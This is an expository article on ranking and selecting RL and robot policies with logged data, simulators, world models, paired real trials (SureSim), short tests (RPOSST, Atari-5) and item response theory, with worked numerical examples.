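Logged data are most useful for shortening a long list of candidates. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues suspect that fitted Q-evaluation usually puts good candidates near the top, even when its first choice is poor. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) ranks candidates on past data held out from training and sends only the top few to live tests. If a team cuts 200 candidates to 20, it avoids 90% of the live trials and loses something only if the best candidate was not among the 20.

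A team can reasonably discard a candidate if its estimate is far below the others and the logs contain many examples of what it would do. A low estimate is very weak evidence when the logs contain few such examples. A racing policy with a new way of overtaking may score badly only because the old policy never tried that maneuver, so the new policy should get a few trials before anyone drops it. The team can also check the estimator on past policies whose live performance it already knows. If the estimator can't put those in roughly the right order, as happened on the Atari games, the team shouldn't use its ranking to discard candidates.

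Picking a single winner from logs requires much more. Logs work best when episodes are short and the logging policy chose partly at random and recorded its probabilities. Suppose the candidate that brakes late 80% of the time succeeds in 80% of episodes, however it brakes. With one corner per episode, about three logged episodes give as much information as one live trial. With ten corners it takes about 100, and with 20 about 2,300. A website with millions of one-step visits can therefore choose from its logs if the leader's confidence interval doesn't overlap its rivals'. A racing team will need live trials of its shortlisted candidates.

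## Ranking candidates in simulators and learned world models

A simulator responds to any action, so it can show what a candidate would do in situations that were never logged. A physics simulator computes each response from programmed equations. A learned *world model* is a neural network trained on recordings to predict what happens next, often as video. Like other models fitted to logged data, it can be wrong about actions that are rare in the recordings.

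Developers can test a game-playing policy in the game where it will run. Sony AI trained and raced GT Sophy in the same game, so the physics was exact and only the opponents differed. A robot's simulator is always an approximation, and much recent research is about whether it is good enough for choosing between policies.

### Getting the order right

Simulated scores, like estimates from logged data, can be wrong and still rank the candidates correctly. Li, Hsu and colleagues therefore designed SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for testing robot arms, to rank candidates correctly rather than score them accurately (*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, 2024).

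Researchers measure agreement between simulation and reality in several ways. Pearson correlation, *r*, measures how closely the simulated and real scores follow a straight line. Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order. If *d* is the difference between a policy's simulated rank and its real rank, then for *n* policies without ties

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Neither measure shows how much a wrong order would cost. Li and colleagues proposed *mean maximum rank violation*, or MMRV, for that purpose. For each policy, it finds the others that the simulator places on the wrong side of it and takes the largest gap in real performance. It then averages these gaps over all the policies:

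MMRV = (1/*n*) Σᵢ maxⱼ |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ| × [1 if the simulator reverses *i* and *j*, otherwise 0]

where *R*ᵢ is the real success rate of policy *i*. Zero is a perfect score. Here are four policies and two simulators, with invented success rates:

| Policy | Real robot | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 65% | 50% |
| C | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| D | 20% | 15% | 20% |

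Each simulator swaps one pair of neighbors, so for both, Σ *d*² is 2 and the rank correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Simulator 1 swaps A and B, which are 10 points apart, so its MMRV is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0 + 0)/4, or 0.05. Simulator 2 swaps C and D, which are 30 points apart, so its MMRV is 0.15. The Pearson correlation is 0.97 for simulator 1 and 0.79 for simulator 2.

A team using simulator 1 would pick B and lose 10 points, while a team using simulator 2 would pick the best policy, even though simulator 1 looks better. These measures all count mistakes anywhere in the ranking, but a team that deploys one policy cares mostly about the top.

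MMRV limits the regret, but only weakly when there are many candidates. If the simulator's first choice isn't the best policy, the simulator must have ranked those two in the wrong order, so the largest rank violation for each is at least the gap in their real performance. Without ties, the regret is therefore at most *n*/2 times the MMRV. With 200 candidates, an MMRV of 0.005 would still allow a regret of 50 points.

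A learned world model can rank policies well overall and still misplace the best one. *PrimeSim* (2026) tested two world models on eight robot policies whose success rates in a physics simulator ranged from 29% to 85%. One model ranked all eight correctly. The other had a rank correlation of 0.90 but underestimated the success rates of the three strongest policies by 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 percentage points. It put the best policy at 66.7% instead of 85%, behind the policies that scored 82% and 79% in the simulator.

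### How well simulators have ranked robot policies

Li and colleagues built SIMPLER by placing photographs of real backgrounds behind simulated objects, recoloring the objects and the arm to match, and adjusting the simulated joints until the arm followed recorded motions. They compared it with the common shortcut of measuring how much a policy's actions differ from those in held-out demonstrations. On six policies, the shortcut had a correlation of 0.31 with real success and an MMRV of 0.375, compared with 0.92 and 0.056 for SIMPLER.

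SIMPLER's pasted backgrounds work only with a fixed camera, and many newer policies also use a camera on the robot's wrist. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead rebuilds the scene in three dimensions from a two-to-five-minute video. A technique called Gaussian splatting turns the video into a cloud of small colored discs that a computer can draw from any angle. Software also extracts solid surfaces so that a physics simulator can calculate collisions, and a generative model makes 3D models of the movable objects from photographs. A new scene usually takes less than an hour, including under 20 minutes of human work. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), which also uses rebuilt scenes, reports that its simulated results agreed with real rankings in eight of nine comparisons.

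In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind tested robot policies in a video generator, Veo, instead of a physics simulator. Its researchers trained Veo on robot data to predict the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's planned movements. The policy chooses movements based on the generated images, Veo generates the next images, and this repeats for eight seconds of simulated time. People then watch the video and judge whether the robot succeeded. *RoboWorld* (2026) describes a similar loop with a language model as the judge.

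*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) and *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026) test their world models, HF-WM and SkeLAM, by replaying the actions each policy took in real sessions. This is a fair check of the world models, but it doesn't save any real trials, because each policy must first run in real trials to produce those actions.

| System | Policies | Test episodes | Agreement with real results |
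|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER, physics simulator | 6 | about 1,500 in all | *r* = 0.92, MMRV = 0.056 |
| PolaRiS, rebuilt scenes | 4 | 20 real ones per policy in each of 6 scenes | *r* = 0.9 on average, 0.81 in the worst scene |
| Veo, video model | 8 | more than 1,600 real ones, some in altered scenes | accurate ranking, success rates too low |
| RoboWorld, video model | 8 | existing results from a public leaderboard | *r* = 0.99, ρ = 0.97 |
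| HF-WM, replayed actions | 6 | 540 real ones | *r* = 0.98, MMRV = 0.002 |
| SkeLAM, replayed actions | 7 | 105 real ones | *r* = 0.61, ρ = 0.53 |

Choosing between these systems by their correlations would be a mistake. The policies and tasks differ, and telling two such correlations apart takes several hundred pairs of real and simulated trials, according to the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026). Each system's developers also produced their own figures.

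*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) found weaker agreement between simulated and real rankings. It proposed no simulator of its own and compared three existing ones, using five policies, 1,115 real trials and 11,800 simulated ones. It ranked the policies separately under changes to the scene's appearance, the layout, the wording of the instruction and the objects. The average rank correlation was 0.70 for REALM, 0.58 for VLA-Arena and 0.40 for SIMPLER.

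These tests produced 11 simulated rankings, and eight of them had the right policy at the top. But π0.5 was the best policy in eight of the 11 cases, so a team that always chose it would have been right just as often without running any simulation. The rank correlation was a poor guide to whether the top pick was right. REALM's ranking under changes in appearance had a correlation of 0.6 but the wrong policy at the top, while SIMPLER's ranking under changes in wording had a correlation of only 0.2 but the right one.

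Some of the disagreement may come from noise in the real trials. Each real ranking is based on about 45 trials per policy, which gives a standard error of up to 7 points, so even a perfect simulator would sometimes have disagreed with it.

SIMPLER probably did better in 2024 partly because its six policies included a checkpoint from the beginning of training, which made them easier to rank, as in the DOPE benchmark. Suppose a simulator's errors differ from policy to policy with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the true success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the correlation between simulated and true success rates is 20/√(20² + 5²), or 0.97. Among 20 finalists with a standard deviation of 3 points, it is 3/√(3² + 5²), or 0.51. Picking the finalist with the highest simulated success rate then has an expected regret of 2.7 points, compared with 5.6 for picking at random. Running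 more simulated episodes won't reduce this regret, because the errors come from the simulator rather than from chance variation between episodes.

Policies trained on real images can also do badly in a simulator just because its images look slightly wrong. Jain and colleagues therefore train every candidate briefly on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes before testing it. In *A Practical Recipe*, similar training raised REALM's average rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.875. Both papers warn that too much of this training makes simulated and real results agree less. The training also changes the candidates, so the networks tested are not quite the ones the team plans to deploy, and it may help some candidates more than others.

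### Failures that look like successes

Veo's predicted success rates were too low, while *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports scores that were slightly too high, but both rankings still agreed well with real-world results. Errors that depend on how a policy fails are more dangerous because they can change the ranking.

World models sometimes show a failed grasp as a success. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that a baseline world model did this most noticeably for policies that rarely succeeded. These errors can rank a worse policy above a better one. Suppose policy A succeeds in 70 of 100 attempts, misses its grasp in 10 and reaches for the wrong object in 20. Policy B succeeds in 65, misses its grasp in 30 and reaches for the wrong object in 5. If the world model turns half of the missed grasps into successes, A scores 75% and B scores 80%.

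*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026) tests whether seven world models reproduce the way policies fail. On a set of simulated two-armed tasks, the models' rates of planning and execution failures were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average. Even the model that best tracked success rates was poor at predicting which policies fail at which stage of a task. The researchers also moved, turned or resized objects just enough to lower a policy's success rate. The world models underestimated the change in 95% of these tests, so a team relying on them would overestimate its candidates' robustness.

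Including failures in a world model's training data helps it predict failures. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a world model only on successful demonstrations. For attempts that had failed on a real arm, 90% of the model's predictions looked like successes. Adding verified failures to the training data cut this to 33%.

Video models build up images in repeated steps, and using fewer steps to save computing time can also change the ranking. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some models ranked two robot policies in the reverse of their real order when the steps were cut from ten to two.

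### Policies that exploit the simulator

The policies in the table of systems were trained mainly on recordings of real robots. Reinforcement learning in a simulator reinforces whatever scores well there, including behavior that works only because of the simulator's errors. If the team then ranks its candidates in the same simulator, the top-ranked policy may be the one that best exploits those errors.

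In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train nine navigation policies in a simulator called Habitat, then ran them in a real room with obstacles and in a 3D scan of the same room, with 405 runs in each. In Habitat, a robot that hit a wall slid along it, and policies learned to use this to cut corners, but the real robot stopped when it touched a wall. Nearly all the policies had success rates close to 100% in simulation, while their real success rates varied widely, and the correlation between the two was only 0.18.

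The researchers also scored efficiency from 0 to 1, based on success and path length. The policy that scored highest on the robot, at 0.74, also scored highest in simulation, at 0.81. Two policies trained with sliding came within 0.01 of it in simulation, at 0.80, but scored only 0.58 and 0.61 on the robot.

Turning sliding off raised the correlation for success to 0.84. This figure is probably a little too high because Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of simulator settings on the same nine policies and kept the best, and choosing the policy with the highest score inflates that score in the same way.

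Policies can also exploit errors in a learned world model. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes a humanoid robot policy that learned to move the robot's hand into a lifting pose, which made the box jump into its grasp in the world model. The researchers ran this policy on the real robot and used recordings of what happened to correct the world model.

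*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that such problems are hard to rule out. The paper calls a world model exploitable if the model reverses the true order of any two policies. When the policies can vary continuously, as they do in training, a model must reverse at least one pair unless it orders them all correctly or scores them all the same. A finite list of candidates may contain no reversed pair, but the paper found no general conditions that guarantee this.

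Optimization can inflate a simulated score even if the simulator's settings are right on average. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) considers policies trained on a random sample of simulators with different physical properties, such as friction. The winner's curse applies here as it does with random trials, because the policy that does best on the sample suits those particular simulators. Its score there therefore overstates its expected performance in the target environment.

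A team can reduce the risk of choosing a policy that exploits the simulator by ranking its candidates in a simulator that none of them trained in. A trick that depends on how one simulator models collisions is less likely to work in another. The team can also test each finalist in a few real trials. If one finalist's score drops much more than the others' between simulation and the real trials, it may have been exploiting the simulator.

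### Correcting simulated scores with a few real trials

Real trials can also correct the simulated scores directly. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* does this with SureSim, a method based on *prediction-powered inference*, which combines a few accurate measurements with many cheap predictions. For one policy, it works like this:

1. Draw test conditions at random from the deployment distribution and build a simulated copy of each.
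2. Run the policy in all the copies.
3. Pick *n* of the conditions at random and run the policy there on the real robot as well.
4. In each of these pairs, subtract the simulated result from the real one. The average difference, called the *rectifier*, estimates the simulator's bias.
5. Add the rectifier to the average simulated score.

In the simplest version, the simulated average comes from the *N* conditions that have no real trial:

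*V̂* = (1/*N*) Σ *f*ⱼ + (1/*n*) Σ (*Y*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ)

Here *f* is a simulated result and *Y* is a real one. The first sum covers the *N* extra simulations, and the second covers the *n* pairs. The simulated results in the two sums cancel on average, leaving the real success rate no matter how biased the simulator is.

Suppose a team runs 50 pairs, with these results:

| | Simulation succeeds | Simulation fails |
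|---|---|---|
| Real robot succeeds | 30 | 2 |
| Real robot fails | 8 | 10 |

The policy succeeded in 64% of the real trials and 76% of their simulated copies, so the rectifier is −12 points. It succeeded in 80% of 1,000 other simulated conditions, which gives a corrected estimate of 80 − 12, or 68%. This is higher than the 64% measured in real trials because the 50 paired conditions seem to have been slightly harder than average, which the team could not have known from the real trials alone.

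The standard error is 6.2 points, compared with 6.8 for the 50 real trials alone. Without a simulator, the team would have needed about 60 real trials to get the same precision. A million extra simulations would lower the standard error only to 6.1 points, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from having just 50 pairs.

### When the pairing saves real trials

Once there are many simulations, the error depends on how much the difference *Y* − *f* varies from pair to pair. The method saves real trials only if that difference varies less than the real results do:

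Var(*Y*) + Var(*f*) − 2 Cov(*Y*, *f*) < Var(*Y*)

If real and simulated results have equal variance, the method saves real trials only when the correlation between them is above 0.5. In the example the correlation is 0.55, so the saving is small. With no correlation, the method would need twice as many real trials as ordinary testing.

SureSim reduced noise in its simulated results by averaging 20 simulated runs, from slightly different starting positions, for each real run. The tests used 60 pairs of real and simulated results at a time. For a policy trained to pick up a tomato and tested on many other objects, the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.72, and SureSim needed more than 25% fewer real trials. For π0, a general-purpose policy tested from four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59, and SureSim needed over 20% fewer real trials.

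Without the hardest of the four positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and SureSim saved nothing. The simulator's results separated the hard position from the easy ones but didn't predict the smaller differences among the easy ones. A team whose finalists succeed in most conditions may have the same problem.

These correlations are calculated across test conditions for a single policy, whereas those for SIMPLER and the other systems are calculated across policies. A simulator could get every candidate's average right but predict failures in the wrong trials. It would then rank the candidates perfectly, but pairing its results with real trials would not reduce the number of real trials needed.

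Choosing between finalists also requires paired real and simulated trials for each of them. *Beyond Binary Success* notes that existing methods for combining real and simulated trials don't address comparisons between policies. The formula can be adapted by running two finalists in the same conditions and letting *Y* be the difference between their real results and *f* the difference between their simulated results. This helps only if the simulator can predict the conditions in which one finalist beats the other, which is harder than predicting which conditions are difficult.

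The team may not know in advance how many pairs it needs. With ordinary confidence intervals, checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they look good makes errors more likely. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) combines real and simulated results in intervals that remain valid whenever the team stops testing. If the first few dozen pairs show little correlation, the team should stop simulating and use the rest of its budget for real trials.

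## Building a small test that stands in for a large one

A team needs real trials to correct a simulator and to choose between finalist policies that the simulator can't separate. It can save some of those trials by finding a few test conditions whose results predict the result across all conditions.

RPOSST ("robust population optimization for a small set of test cases") builds a small test that stands in for a large one. Sony AI's researchers used it when they had to release one version of GT Sophy in 2023. Morrill and colleagues designed it to produce a fixed test that a team can reuse on every later batch of policies, so that scores from different months remain comparable.

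### Starting from a table of results

RPOSST begins with *tuning policies*, which are the policies that already exist when the team builds the test. The team runs each of them in every condition in the pool and records the average results. Here is an invented example with four conditions and three tuning policies:

| Condition | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
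| B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Average of all four | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Suppose the team can afford only two conditions for each future candidate and wants the score on those two to match the average over all four. With conditions A and B at equal weights, policy 1 scores 0.95 instead of 0.6, an error of 0.35. The table shows the largest error for any of the three policies, first with equal weights and then with the best possible weights:

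| Pair | Largest error, equal weights | Largest error, best weights |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| A and C | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| A and D | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| B and C | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| B and D | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| C and D | 0.35 | 0.30 |

With equal weights, the pair A and D ties with the pair B and C. Weighting A by 0.385 and D by 0.615 breaks the tie by cutting that pair's largest error to 0.03. Neither is a good test alone, because A is the easiest condition and D the hardest. A overstates every policy's performance by 0.3 or 0.4 and D understates it by 0.2 or 0.3, so with these weights the errors nearly cancel.

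Sony AI gives an example with five opponents of increasing strength and results from −1 to +1. Testing against the middle opponent alone gives an error of at most 0.6. Testing against only the strongest gives errors of up to 1.4 and the same score for four of the five policies, since only one policy can hold that opponent to a draw. In Morrill and colleagues' figures for the same example, two well-chosen opponents reduce the largest error to 0.2, and three weighted opponents reduce it to 0.07.

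### New candidates and changing priorities

The team will use the test on policies that don't exist yet. If the next training run produces mostly aggressive drivers, a test that is accurate on average but poor for aggressive drivers will be unreliable for most of the new policies. The team may also change its mind about how much each condition matters.

RPOSST represents both kinds of uncertainty as a list of pairs, each with a probability. Each pair combines a tuning policy with a set of weights for the full pool, called a target distribution. For a given pair, the error is

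error = | Σ *u*(*c*) · *A*(*c*, π) − Σ *w*(*c*) · *A*(*c*, π) |

where *A*(*c*, π) is policy π's result in condition *c*, *u* holds the short test's weights, which are zero for the conditions it leaves out, and *w* is the target distribution.

The designers in the example might later decide that condition C should count for half of the total, with the other three sharing the rest equally. Policy 1's full score would then be 0.47 instead of 0.60. The short test gives Policy 1 only one score, so that score must be off by at least 0.07 under one of the two weightings. Putting a weight of one third on A and two thirds on D keeps the error for Policy 1 to 0.07, and the errors for the other two policies are smaller. A longer test couldn't do better, because the remaining error comes from the designers not having settled on the weights.

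### A game against a pessimist

Morrill and colleagues treat building the test as a game between a protagonist and an antagonist. The protagonist proposes a few conditions and their weights. The computer draws *N* pairs at random from the list, and the antagonist keeps the *k* pairs on which the proposed test is most wrong. The protagonist's loss is the average error over those *k* pairs. Katherine Chen and Michael Bowling introduced this kind of criterion, called *k-of-N robustness*, in 2012.

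The values of *k* and *N* set how pessimistic the test is. If *k* equals *N*, the antagonist has no choice and the protagonist minimizes the average error. If *k* is 1 and *N* is large, the protagonist prepares for nearly the worst case. When A and D have equal weights, the errors for the three policies are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.10. If the policies are equally likely, the average error is 0.067. If the antagonist picks the worse of two random draws, the expected error rises to 0.078, and with many draws it approaches 0.10.

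If *N* grows without limit while the ratio *k*/*N* stays fixed, the loss no longer depends on chance. It becomes the average error over the worst *k*/*N* share of the pairs, which financial analysts call *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR. In the example, the CVaR for the worst half is 0.083. A computer can calculate CVaR exactly from a finite list of pairs, so Morrill and colleagues use the CVaR version in all their experiments, with the share set at 1%.

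They also describe a version in which the antagonist can't see which conditions the protagonist picked. The protagonist's best strategy is then to draw a new random set of conditions for each test, which is less practical because two candidates could get different tests, so their scores would not be comparable.

### Finding the weights and the conditions

For any given set of conditions, RPOSST finds the weights with a learning method called *regret matching+*. The method keeps a running total *q*(*c*) for each condition and updates it after every round:

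*q*(*c*) ← max(0, *q*(*c*) + *g*(*c*))

*g*(*c*) is the antagonist's policy's test score minus its result in condition *c* if the test score was too high, and the result minus the test score if it was too low. A condition's total therefore rises when more weight on that condition would have reduced the error. Each condition's weight in the next round is proportional to its total.

These are the first five rounds for A and D if the antagonist always picks the worst policy:

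| Round | Weight on A | Weight on D | Largest error | Worst policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | Policy 3, scored too high |
| 2 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | Policy 1, scored too low |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.22 | Policy 3, scored too high |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.05 | Policy 3, scored too high |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.19 | Policy 1, scored too low |

In round 1, policy 3 scores 0.5 on the test, with 0.8 in A and 0.2 in D. The total for A would fall to −0.3, so the method resets it to zero, and the total for D rises to 0.3. All the weight moves to D, which is too much, and the next round moves some of it back. The swings shrink, but a later round can still be worse than an earlier one, so the CVaR version stores the weights from the best round and returns them.

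RPOSST does this for every possible set of conditions and keeps the set with the smallest loss. When the game involves random draws, the losses are noisy, so RPOSST makes this choice with a best-arm method, which finds the best of several options from noisy samples.

The method is practical only for small tests because the number of possible sets grows quickly with test size. A pool of 46 conditions contains 1,035 pairs, which a laptop can check in about 90 seconds. A pool of 500 contains about 125,000 pairs, 21 million sets of three and 255 billion sets of five. For larger tests, the team can choose a few conditions, fix them, and search for the next few, although this may miss the best combination.

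### What the theorem guarantees

For the CVaR version, Morrill and colleagues prove that after *T* rounds the chosen test's loss is close to that of the best possible test with *m* conditions. The gap shrinks in proportion to √(*m*/*T*), so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Over many rounds, regret matching+ does almost as well on average as any fixed weights could have done, and the best round is at least as good as the average.

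With results between 0 and 1, two conditions and 500 rounds, the bound in the proof is 0.13. That is larger than most errors anyone would accept, so the theorem is mainly a reason to trust that more rounds help. For the version with random draws, the bound holds only with a certain probability, and requiring a higher probability makes it looser.

The theorem compares the chosen test only with other tests of the same size, all of which may be poor. It covers the tuning policies, but the same guarantee extends to a new candidate if its results are a mixture of theirs. For example, a driver that tossed a coin before each race and then drove as policy 1 or policy 2 would be such a mixture. Its signed error would be the average of theirs, so its absolute error couldn't exceed the larger of their absolute errors.

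Now suppose training produces a policy that scores 0.9 in A, 0.1 in B, 0.1 in C and 0.5 in D. This policy isn't a mixture of the tuning policies, because every such mixture scores at least 0.2 in B and in C. On the short test, it scores 0.385 × 0.9 + 0.615 × 0.5, or 0.65, while policies 1 and 2 score 0.57 and 0.59. Its average over all four conditions is 0.40. A team using the short test would therefore pick it, getting an average score 0.2 lower than with policy 1 or 2 and overestimating its performance by 0.25.

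If every candidate's test score is within ε of its full-pool score, the candidate with the highest test score has a full-pool score at most 2ε below the best, because its test score can be up to ε too high and the best candidate's up to ε too low. For mixtures of the three tuning policies, this gap is at most about 0.06.

Morrill and colleagues therefore advise choosing tuning policies that are as varied as possible, including weak and extreme ones, or at least producing them the same way as the future candidates. Checkpoints saved throughout training are a convenient source.

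### Racing, poker and 46 opponents

Morrill and colleagues tested RPOSST on two-player games, where each policy can also serve as an opponent and therefore as a test condition. In the main experiments, they hid 20% of the policies, built a test from the rest, and measured its errors on the hidden ones. They repeated this with 100 random splits. They used four target distributions, ranging from equal weights to weights that favored the harder opponents.

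They compared RPOSST with five simpler methods. *Minimax uniform* gives the chosen conditions equal weights and picks the set with the smallest worst-case error. It has two variants, one that takes the worst case only over policies and another that takes it only over target distributions. *Miniaverage uniform* minimizes the average error. *Iterative minimax* adds one condition at a time, as some exam designers do.

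The simplest game was Racing Arrows, which imitates one car trying to overtake another. Both players secretly choose an angle between 0 and 180 degrees. The follower has a speed of 1 and the leader 0.8, and each travels forward by its speed times the sine of its angle. If the angles are within 18 degrees of each other, the leader blocks the follower and wins. Otherwise the player who travels farther wins. RPOSST and minimax uniform did about equally well on the hardest cases, and both clearly beat the other methods. In a larger version with 500 policies, Morrill and colleagues built the test from only 20, and RPOSST was still almost always among the best methods.

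The poker data came from the Annual Computer Poker Competition. It covered 12 programs from the 2012 limit event, where bets have fixed sizes, and 15 from the 2017 no-limit event. RPOSST had a substantial advantage in 2017, which the researchers attribute to its ability to use unequal weights. In 2012 it was one of several methods with similarly low errors. The poker lists had no more than 48 equally likely pairs, so each pair had a probability of over 2%, and the worst 1% was always the single worst pair. These results support preparing for the worst case but don't show whether a milder setting would do better.

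The most realistic experiment used one-on-one races in Gran Turismo 7. The candidates were 43 checkpoints from one training run and three of the game's built-in drivers, and each pairing raced 20 times. RPOSST had the lowest errors on the four hardest cases. When the test had two opponents, RPOSST chose opponents 16 and 41 in 90 of the 100 repetitions.

Opponent 41 wins about half of its races, so it splits the candidates well. Opponent 16 is weaker, but only the strongest candidates beat it almost every time, and the worst ones lose to it. Races against these two opponents identified policies 1, 29 and 43 as the best, as did the races against all 46. Policy 1 was a built-in driver with an overpowered car, so 29 and 43 were the strongest trained policies.

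This consistency makes a test easier to explain, but simpler methods can achieve it too. Iterative minimax chose the same pair in 87 repetitions, and the variant that considered only policies did so in 92. Both methods settled on different pairs from RPOSST. Minimax uniform switched between two pairs, while miniaverage uniform chose no pair more than five times.

In a second version of the experiment, both drivers scored −1 if their cars touched. The researchers left out the built-in drivers, which avoid collisions, so 43 opponents remained. All the methods had larger errors than before, and none was clearly better than the others. A collision depends on how two particular drivers behave near each other, and that is probably harder to predict from races against two other opponents than which driver is faster.

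In the experiments, methods designed to handle the worst-case policy usually did better than those designed to handle only the worst-case target distribution. The differences between the methods were typically smaller with other test lengths and larger hidden groups. A team without time to implement RPOSST could instead try every small set of conditions at equal weights and keep the one with the smallest worst-case error, which in many cases would do nearly as well.

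### When a short test is worth building

Racing 46 policies against each other 20 times takes about 20,700 races. With that matrix of results, each new candidate needs 40 races instead of 920, so the races saved exceed the races spent building the matrix after about 24 new candidates. A team that will choose only once, from policies it already has, gains nothing by building it.

Morrill and colleagues didn't compare RPOSST with the obvious alternative of racing each candidate against opponents drawn at random. Forty random races give an unbiased estimate of any policy's win rate, with a standard error of at most 8 percentage points, and don't require a matrix. Forty races against two fixed opponents can be just as noisy, and those two may also misrepresent the other 44. A short fixed test is most useful when each condition requires a person or takes a long time to set up, as with robots.

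RPOSST also does not account for noise in the matrix. A win rate from 20 races has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points, but the algorithm treats it as exact. It then picks the pair with the smallest error out of 1,035, so the chosen pair tends to look more accurate than it is (the winner's curse). The hidden policies give a fairer estimate, but in Gran Turismo they came from the same training run as most of the tuning policies. Results for a checkpoint saved between two others are probably much easier to predict than results for a policy trained with a new reward.

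The pool of test conditions has to resemble deployment, because RPOSST can only reproduce the score over the conditions it was given. A pool of AI drivers, for example, contains no one who lunges at the car ahead, as human players did in GT Sophy's 2021 tests. If the policy will race against humans, the score over that pool is misleading, and RPOSST's smaller test will reproduce it.

Developers can also train against a short test once they know what is in it. A policy that practices against opponents 16 and 41 may learn to exploit their habits and score well without improving against other opponents. *Atari-5* (Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter, 2022) addresses a similar risk by providing two separate sets of games, one for developing an algorithm and another for reporting its score.

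Atari-5 is a set of five games that stands in for a benchmark of 57 Atari video games. Aitchison and colleagues collected published results for 62 algorithms. They then tried every set of five games, using linear regression to predict each algorithm's median score over all the games. Predictions from the best set were typically within about 10% of the true median. Predictions from seven games used in an early and influential paper were off by about 39%, worse than those from the best single game in Atari-5, which were off by 27%.

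Aitchison and colleagues also prove that no subset can always preserve the true order, since two policies may do equally well on the chosen games while one is better on a game left out. If no weight is negative, though, a policy that does at least as well as another in every game never scores lower. Atari-5 predicts poorly for games that require a lot of exploration before the first reward, and Aitchison and colleagues recommend testing those games separately if they matter.

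### Methods from school exams

Exam designers have their own way to find informative questions, called *item response theory*. It gives each student an ability θ and each question a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, which measures how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) applies the usual formula to AI agents:

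probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

The information that one result provides about ability is *a*²*p*(1 − *p*), where *a* is the task's discrimination and *p* is the probability of success. This is highest when *p* is 50%. A task that a candidate passes half the time is as informative as 25 equally discriminating tasks that it passes 99% of the time. Opponent 41 is useful for the same reason, because it wins about half of its races.

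In *adaptive testing*, the computer updates its estimate of a candidate's ability after every result, then picks the task whose result would be most informative at that ability. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) does this for programming agents on SWE-bench Verified. Each agent combines a language model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step. The method starts from a prediction based on how the agent's model and scaffold have performed in other combinations.

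The model gives each policy a single ability score, so it can't represent policies with different strengths. If every question has positive discrimination, a policy with a higher ability must have a better chance on all of them. In the four-condition example, policy 1 beats policy 2 in A and B but loses to it in C and D, so no pair of abilities fits. RPOSST works directly from the table without this assumption. That makes it more suitable for games, where one policy may beat strong opponents and lose to weak ones, but it needs many trials to fill in the table accurately.

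Item response theory works better when the questions all measure the same thing. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) built three fixed 25-question tests for language models. Compared with random questions, the tests had errors 24% lower for how strictly a model refuses requests, 15% lower for truthfulness, and only 3% lower for harm that depends on context. On three of the individual safety benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen questions had errors 18% to 34% lower than ten random ones.

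A fixed test estimated the average over the whole collection better than random questions did at sizes from 10 to 50, but worse at larger sizes. This is probably because the error of a random sample keeps shrinking as the sample grows, while a fixed selection retains any mismatch with the full collection. Adaptive testing beat random questions at every size.

The savings also depend on the questions. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that adaptive testing needed about a hundredth of the questions on benchmarks where discrimination varied widely, but saved less where the questions were about equally informative.

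A simpler rule keeps only tasks of medium difficulty. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) selected tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had passed, which removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. The savings are considerable, since running one agent on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified cost a median of $163. The rule fails when a benchmark has few medium tasks, as with SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems that had only four.

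Across eight benchmarks, the best selection methods had rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 with the full results, even for new scaffolds or later agents. Predictions of the actual scores worsened much more. They explained 90% of the variation in the easiest comparison, but 65% for new scaffolds and 54% when Ndzomga held out a random fifth of the agents.

### Candidates better than any before

Each of these methods uses earlier policies or models to identify informative conditions. The next batch may be different, and a team usually hopes it will be better. If future drivers beat opponent 41 in 99% of races, racing that opponent no longer helps distinguish them.

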